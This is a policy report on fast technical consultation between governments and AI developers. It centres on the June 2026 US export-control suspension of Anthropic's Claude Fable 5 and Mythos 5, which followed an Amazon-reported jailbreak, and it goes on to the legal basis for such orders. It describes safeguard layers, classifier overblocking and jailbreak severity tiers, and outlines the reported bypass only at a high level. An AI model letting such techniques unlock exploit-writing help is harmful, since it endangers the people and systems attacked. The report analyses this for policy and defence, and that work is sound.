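# Fast technical consultation between governments and AI developers when access to a model is in dispute

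## What an access dispute is and why its technical questions are urgent

An access dispute is a disagreement between a government and an AI developer over whether a model may be available, or to whom. The government believes the model is too dangerous to offer in its present form, and the developer believes it is safe enough. The US government had two such disputes in June 2026, one with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

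An access dispute can begin when an official learns from a report that researchers have found a way around a model's safeguards, the measures that hinder misuse. The technique may have little practical use, or it may be a working tool for breaking into banks, and the official can rarely tell which from a written summary. To find out, someone has to run the technique on the model, examine the output, and try the same task on other models to see whether this one gives any more help. That takes engineers and access to the model, and the official may have neither.

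In the United States, the natural body to consult is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most advanced models. The government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, describes it as tiny, with 10 million dollars a year (about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets) and no permanent head. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that the industry has no common way to describe how severe a bypass is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. The developer has the engineers and the access, but it also has a large financial stake in the answer.

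### How a hosted model works, and what surrounds it

Claude Fable 5, the model at the centre of the Anthropic dispute, is a hosted model. Its weights, the enormous file of numbers that makes up the model, stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Users send requests to these servers and get back only the model's answers. The developer can therefore cut off every user within hours, keep records of use, and put other software between the user and the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

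Much of the protection comes from that other software. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as several layers, none of them perfect alone. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also restricts who can use which version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that staff can look for patterns of misuse. It also uses safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and outputs and block the ones that look dangerous. In the version that Anthropic put online in July, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

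A classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). In cybersecurity the two kinds of request can look almost the same, because defenders and intruders ask similar questions when they look for a flaw. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this deliberate overblocking the safety margin. According to The Hacker News (2026), the cyber classifier covers scouting a target, moving from machine to machine inside a network, and writing exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in). The Hacker News also reports that an outside partner tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques and got no help from Fable 5 with any harmful single-message request. That is a good result against known techniques, but it does not show how Fable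 5 would respond to new ones.

A jailbreak, which some sources call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Its severity depends on how much it unlocks. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin and unlocks something that was probably harmless anyway, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had already conceded, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and that narrower ones work against every safeguard in the industry. If that is right, knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model is almost no basis for a decision.

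Developers can also change safeguards much faster than models. Retraining a large model from scratch takes months. A classifier is a separate and far smaller system, so the developer can collect examples of the new trick, train the classifier on them, test it and deploy it without changing the main model. If the classifier gives each request a score, the developer can respond even faster by lowering the score at which it blocks requests, though this causes more false positives.

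During the June suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. Gulf News noted in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. Anthropic has not said how many days the work took, but it was at most the 18 days between the government's order and its withdrawal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a wider revision that took several weeks, in which the company rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts for comments, built new training data and retrained the classifier. Afterwards, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. It therefore seems realistic to expect a patch against one known technique to take days and a revision of what a classifier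 blocks across a whole field to take weeks.

This means the evidence in the official's report can go out of date within days. The developer may have replaced the safeguards by Friday if researchers defeated them on Tuesday, and somebody has to check whether the new ones hold.

### Released models, planned releases and the government's own use

Access disputes fall into three kinds, according to what the government wants to control. In the first, it wants to restrict a model that people already use. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, a Commerce Department export-control directive forbade giving them to foreign persons without a licence, which led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone.

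A government may instead want to hold back a model that a developer is about to release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. An unnamed source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI agreed, and wrote in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for that Thursday. The source described this as a green light, but a White House official rejected that description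 and said that "no such permission is required or granted".

The third kind of dispute concerns the government's own use of a model, or its early access for testing. In March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, after the company refused to drop contractual limits on how the government could use its models, chiefly for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) reports that a California court struck down one designation in August, that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September, and that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case.

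The main subject here is disputes over released models and planned releases. These depend partly on facts that engineers can check, unlike a quarrel over contract terms, which no laboratory test could have settled.

### Who takes part

The developer knows the safeguards best and is the only party that can change them quickly. When customers reach the model through a cloud host, the host has to act too. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own services. When the government lifted the June controls, access through those clouds came back separately from access through Anthropic.

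Outside researchers often find the weakness. In June they worked for Amazon, which both helped raise the alarm and sold the model. Such overlaps may well recur, because few firms have the staff for this work. A testing institute such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can repeat what the researchers did and say whether it holds up. Other officials have the power to restrict a model, in this case those at the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the June letter. Someone other than the official who gives the order therefore has to judge the evidence, and the report has to reach that official with its qualifications intact.

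Users also bear many of the consequences, though they have no part in the decision. In an article from IBM, a Glasswing participant, one of the company's engineers advises businesses to plan for sudden regulatory action against the AI products they rely on. Users abroad are even more exposed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the June cut-off showed allied countries they can lose a leading model overnight if the US government chooses. It predicts that some of them will respond by relying more on open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

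### Two ways to be wrong

One mistake an official can make when deciding fast is to suspend a model that adds little danger. Anthropic says the government did this in June, when it pulled a product used by hundreds of millions of people in response to a reported technique that exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In an open letter summarised by Avcioglu (2026), security executives and researchers similarly argued that the two models had no unique capabilities and that limiting access could weaken cyber defence, since defenders use these models to find security flaws before attackers do.

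The other mistake is to leave a model available when it adds a great deal of risk. The government published little of its evidence in June, but there were serious reasons to worry, many of them in Anthropic's own documents. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, and only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, so a report that someone had got past them was bound to alarm national security officials. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Organisations often take days or weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public. The stakes may be higher in biology, where Anthropic says misuse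 could be catastrophic.

Leaving a dangerous model on the market is a worse mistake than suspending a harmless one, and this pushes a badly informed official towards suspension. Suppose the first mistake does 99 times as much harm per day as the second. An official who wants to minimise expected harm should then suspend a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 100, the point at which the two expected losses are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). These figures are invented, and the real ratio is unknown. Still, an official who has only a second-hand account of a jailbreak will find it hard to get the estimate below 1 in 100. A test might lower it enough by showing that an older model already on the market does the same thing.

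Anthropic objects that this reasoning, applied evenly, would stop every release by every company, since every model has narrow jailbreaks. That is a fair point against treating any jailbreak as sufficient reason to stop a release. It is much weaker against an official who asks what this particular jailbreak unlocks and cannot get an answer. Both sides should want that answer quickly. Anthropic believes it would clear its model, and if the danger is real, the government needs to do more than take a precaution.

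Each day of delay gives attackers more time to learn and use the technique if the model is dangerous and still online, or deprives defenders and paying customers of a tool if it is harmless and offline. Until the review ends, a suspension "pending review" harms those users as much as a final one would. Delaying a planned release causes a milder version of the same problem. GPT-5.6 became widely available about two weeks late, while, as Axios observed, American developers were also competing with increasingly capable Chinese open-source models.

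### What a consultation channel would add

In this report, a consultation channel is a standing arrangement for settling a technical question quickly, with named people, secure means of exchange and time limits. It resembles three more familiar activities.

Pre-release testing is a broad search for problems. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework under which companies can voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days (Fortune, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it had not published the document, the test measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Such testing makes later disputes rarer but does not rule them out. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff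 together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The dispute began three days after the launch.

In incident reporting, the company informs the authorities after something has gone wrong, and information does not flow the other way. Anthropic promised on 30 June to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. This would get the facts to officials sooner, but the pledge is voluntary, sets no deadline in hours, and does not commit the government to showing its own evidence or to replying before it acts.

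In a crisis, lobbying for a favourable decision easily crowds out the technical question. Anthropic officials flew to Washington on the weekend after the June order. The talks involved Lutnick, the National Cyber Director, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's head of public policy, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Avcioglu relays. People at that level can end a dispute, and they may well bring test results, but they also bring the two sides' other disputes, which in Anthropic's case included lawsuits against the government. A consultation channel would have engineers from both sides first work out what the technique lets someone do that they could not do before. No government has announced a channel with all of these parts. The closest thing in the summer of 2026 was the group of OpenAI experts who stayed in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but that arrangement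 covered only one release.

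## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government and Anthropic had no consultation channel, so they worked through their June dispute in phone calls, hurried meetings and letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The export controls lasted 18 days, from the order on 12 June to its withdrawal on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so its users were without it for 19 days. Anthropic gave its account in public posts. The government published very little, and its account comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The two accounts conflict on some basic facts, including whether anyone asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the government ordered it to stop.

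### The release and the Amazon report

Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low when Fable 5 launched. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to use Mythos, the restricted model that Anthropic introduced in April. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with such controls over the foreign company's access (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the access without any such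 threat.

The launch on 9 June did not surprise the government, whose testers at CAISI had already evaluated Fable 5. Accounts differ on what officials told Anthropic after those tests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic gave notice of the date several times and the government did not object. A Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to the company who went further and said the government had approved the release. The press accounts mention no written approval. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said the government had made clear it would treat this launch as the first test of the 2 June executive order. Anthropic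 may have thought the review was over when officials thought it had just begun.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and written it up. On 12 June Anthropic said the technique involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a longer post on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company maintains that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models could do the same. However, its first statement did not mention the exploit code, which a security official would most want to know about.

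Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their sources at Amazon say the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a different account, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter.

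Bessent heard about an engineering finding from a chief executive over the phone, though Axios reports that Amazon also shared its written report with officials that Thursday night. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. According to Fox Business, these companies had also found a way to access the model's full cyber abilities, which would be far more serious than what Anthropic describes. Neither outlet names the companies or explains what they tested, and on 12 June Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

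The White House then asked the NSA for a technical opinion. The agency replied that it believed users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). A White House official told Politico that officials then felt they had "proof", though it is hard to say of what. "Strip away" could mean that one technique gets one kind of answer out of the model, which Anthropic never denied, or that the protections stop working altogether, which it did deny. The NSA's reasoning is not public. If the Post is right that the agency had already been lobbying for export controls, it was also an awkward choice as the only outside check.

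### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others. They tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials say the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Politico that the request came around noon, that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other senior people in the meantime.

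The sides disagree more seriously about whether the calls that followed on Friday were a failed negotiation or only notice of a decision already made. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The source told Axios that Amodei spoke with officials only after they had announced that controls were on the way. Officials say they spent hours trying to avoid an order. One described export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The order arrived nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ended at 2:30pm, so there was time for real discussion, but the timing doesn't show whether officials offered Anthropic the chance to fix the model while it stayed online.

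Amodei took part in three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that would switch off all the guardrails. He asked for more time and information, and would not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that it had to work from a report it believed was the basis for the government's concern. This complaint is fair but narrow, because Amazon had already told the company about the technique. Anthropic lacked only the government's reasons for thinking the technique dangerous.

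Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10pm.

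Reporters who read Lutnick's letter differ on whether it gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reports that he gave none. Freifeld, at Reuters, reports that he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. These accounts could all be true if Lutnick named a general danger but left out the finding behind it. Anthropic's engineers would then have had nothing to test, although lawyers would have had enough to act on.

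The White House may also have had a second reason that it did not share with Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, based on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish how the White House learned of the access or which group was involved. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the claim is true, Amodei's efforts on Friday did not address this concern, since proving that Amazon's technique was harmless would not have ruled out a Chinese group gaining access some other way.

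### The government's case

Officials complained at least as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official speaking to Fox Business used the word "recklessness". Another told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything.

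That last charge is weak, because Anthropic had said publicly at launch that people would inevitably find some jailbreaks. The complaint about attitude is stronger. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and now he was asking them to leave a model online based on the company's own assessment. Even officials who weren't hostile to Anthropic could find that hard to accept.

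David Sacks, an investor, adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest on-the-record defence of the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his post on X, in which he wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks denied that the jailbreak was trivial or that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon. His support for the order carries some weight because he usually opposes regulation, but he has also clashed repeatedly with Anthropic, and he offered no technical evidence.

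In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave the government's account on the record to a House committee. Kessler runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and had been on some of the 12 June calls. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his office had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His testimony is the best evidence that the government did more than accept Amazon's claims. But CAISI had also evaluated Fable 5 before launch, and in the answers S&P Global reports, Kessler did not say whether CAISI tried Amazon's technique before Lutnick signed. He confirmed that the order went through no interagency review and said that this kind of letter doesn't require one.

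### The weekend, the open letter and the talks of 15 June

The two sides began talking in more detail only after the models were offline. Over the weekend, Lutnick held several calls with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck. Anthropic's technical staff met officials by video and flew to Washington, and a person close to the company told Reuters that they were in contact almost every day.

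On Sunday 14 June, security specialists sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and the Associated Press, in SecurityWeek, more than 100. Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 by 16 June, probably because people kept signing. The signatories included Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them used other models for the same work every day. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, and asked the government to commit to an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks in future.

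The agreement of so many experienced defenders is good evidence that the order did some harm, but weaker evidence about the danger. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, so either the signatories underrated it or the company oversold it. If the company is right, the danger depended on how much of Mythos 5's capability the Amazon technique made accessible, which can't be judged from experience with other models.

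Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and signed the letter, was better placed to judge because Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic chose her to read the report, which is a reason for some caution, but hers is the most informed outside opinion on the public record. *Your Cheat Sheet to Anthropic's White House Drama* (2026) reports that other specialists had more mixed views. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, raised a different concern, that the order could teach AI companies to be less open with the government about their models.

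On Monday 15 June the engineers met at the Commerce Department. Anthropic brought Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities; the security researcher Nicholas Carlini; and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards. CAISI researchers and staff from Cairncross's office attended for the government. Reports differ on which senior officials took part. WIRED's source said that Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France and that Cairncross was absent. *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reported that Cairncross helped lead the talks and Lutnick was not involved. Reuters also reported that Cairncross attended.

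The meeting ended without a deal. WIRED's source said Commerce was willing to see Fable 5 return but would probably insist that Anthropic fully resolve the jailbreak first. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought a settlement should also include an acknowledgement from Anthropic that it could have handled the rollout and its communication with the White House better. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, the answer might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". CAISI could test a new classifier but had no way to test a change of attitude.

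### How the models came back

By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Two days later Politico reported a more workable plan for the two sides to restore access and jointly develop a way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous.

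The group involved kept growing. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA alongside Commerce and Cairncross. One source described "scores of meetings" and far more agencies than one technical issue would normally involve. People who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in Fortune (2026) said the friction eased because Anthropic's Brown met Lutnick in person while Amodei stayed in the background.

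On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), saying that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense only because the government had vetted the recipients. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

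A day later, other agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, Axios reported. Imposing the controls had taken about a day with no interagency review, while lifting them took more than two weeks and required the consent of agencies that had no formal say in the original order.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, which cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that the risks had changed, presumably because of the new classifier and Anthropic's promises, and leaves open whether the original order was justified. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was available only to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic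 was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic had made several commitments by then. Some appear in Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June, and the more detailed ones appear in Anthropic's post. DW's description of the 30 June letter is based on a Reuters report.

| What Anthropic undertook to do | Source |
|---|---|
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models | Commerce letter of 26 June, in Axios |
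| Proactively detect and address security risks | Commerce letter of 30 June, in DW |
| Give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Anthropic's post |
| Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards for testing | Anthropic's post |
| Show officials its threat reports before publication and join a government clearinghouse for software flaws | Anthropic's post |
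| Provide staff and computing power for joint security research | Anthropic's post |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the industry | Anthropic's post |

In the same post Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three would help in another dispute. Commerce promised nothing comparable, at least in the parts of its letters that reporters have quoted.

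Anthropic had good reason to settle regardless of who was right about the technique, so its promises do not amount to an admission that the jailbreak was serious. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off its products at any time would have concerned investors. In September Lutnick told Axios that he now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

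### Which delays a prepared channel could have shortened

The first delay was the hour or so it took to get Amodei on the phone. It hardly mattered, but it gave officials a story about a wellness retreat that they were still telling reporters days later. A duty contact on each side with the authority to start an investigation would have prevented the delay.

A more serious delay was the wait for engineers to examine the evidence together. Amazon, Anthropic and the government all apparently knew of the report by Friday, yet the in-person meeting at Commerce came three days after the order. By Friday night Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, could do what the report showed. If CAISI had had the report, the prompts and direct contact with Anthropic's engineers on Thursday evening, it could probably have checked that claim before Lutnick signed the order. The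 result might have gone against Anthropic, particularly if the five other companies had found something worse, but officials would have had a test result on which to base their decision.

It seems the last stretch could have been shorter too. If the agencies had agreed beforehand on whose consent they needed to restore a model, Fable 5 might not have had to wait for the Pentagon and the NSA after the others had finished. The two sides could also have negotiated early access and information sharing while no product was offline.

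Even with a faster channel, Anthropic would still have had to train a new classifier and let CAISI test it. The channel also could not have settled which standard to apply. Engineers can report that no known safeguard stops every jailbreak, but someone with political authority has to decide how much risk to accept. The dispute over the Mythos access list, and any secret intelligence about China, would still have affected how officials approached the talks. If Anthropic's account of Friday is right, the government had decided before the first call, so faster consultation would have helped only if officials had agreed in advance to wait for the answer.

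## What the law requires before a model is restricted

In June, the US government could act within a day because export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict a product by writing to one company. Officials did not have to hear from Anthropic first, publish their evidence or set an end date. The European Commission can also order a model off the market, but it normally has to give its reasons and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. Neither system is designed to settle a technical question within hours.

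| Power | Who may act | Must officials hear the developer first? | What reasons must they give? | How does it end, and who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | Commerce Department | No | Only that a licence is needed because of a risk named in the rules | Commerce withdraws it; appeal inside the department, very narrow court review |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director designates models, but nobody gains a power to block them | No rule, since taking part is voluntary | None; officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Government access lasts up to 30 days; no right to sue under the order |
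| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | European Commission | Yes, except in urgent cases | The exact grounds | Commission decision, sometimes with binding commitments; EU courts |
| American AI Security Act (a bill) | NSA reviews models under Commerce rules | Developer submits its evidence before release | NSA issues recommendations | 30 days, extendable by 30; release allowed if the government is late |

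### The provisions behind the June order

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The section, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows the bureau to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for certain exports. The bureau may do so when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a military intelligence organisation in China, Russia or several other countries, including Iran and North Korea. The phrase "unacceptable risk" in Lutnick's letter therefore comes from the regulation.

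The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For emerging technologies that are essential to national security, it lets Commerce impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export".

Both provisions therefore allow the "is-informed" letter, the notice to one company that Commerce used in June. Commerce normally publishes a rule to restrict a product for everyone, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. It takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, does not publish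 them, and often follows them with public restrictions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Neither provision fits the June order well. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter restricted foreign persons everywhere, including in allied countries. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere, so only a broad restriction removes the risk. That argument is reasonable for an online service, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful.

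Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but it applies only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. The legal commentary on the order mentions no such step for the Claude models. Commerce did ask for public comments in 2018 on a list of emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence, and it might argue that this met the requirement.

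Section 4817(b)(4) also forbids Commerce to use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as publications. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. Because the protection also applies to controls under section 4817, the argument that a model or its answers are informational materials may be stronger than the essay suggests.

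Once a letter arrives, the company ordinarily puts its case by applying for a licence. This procedure suits a manufacturer selling a machine to a known buyer much better than a company offering a chatbot. Section 744.22 requires the applicant to include everything it knows about the military intelligence users or uses concerned. Anthropic could hardly do this for a danger that nobody had described to it. The bureau also reviews these applications with a "presumption of denial".

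The law makes it easier to restrict a product than to release it again. Commerce can send the letter on its own, but licence applications under section 4817 go through a procedure that involves other departments, and Commerce must consider any threat information from the Director of National Intelligence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a repost of a trade-press story, reports that the June letter was to stay in force until the bureau revised or rescinded it by another letter.

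### When access to a model counts as an export

A company can export something without sending it abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If Anthropic gives the weights of a controlled model to an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*.

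Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. This was a real possibility in June, because the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

An ordinary user never sees the weights or the source code, so it is much less clear that they receive an export. Harvard Law Review notes that the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

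Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds that the regulations already deal with a similar problem. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code that a person wrote. Yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a chatbot's answers. I would add that the comparison gets weaker if distillation turns out to be cheap.

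Rozenshtein also raises the theory that a dangerous answer could itself be a controlled export when a foreigner receives it. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a working cyber weapon. On this theory, the legal case would depend on how well the safeguards work, because a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if they failed to stop such answers. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

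These doubts did not help Anthropic in June, because a company that thinks an order goes too far can either ignore it and risk criminal penalties, or obey and argue later. Anthropic obeyed within hours. The caution extended to business customers, whom Greenberg Traurig advised to look for internal tools that might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

### Appeals and the courts

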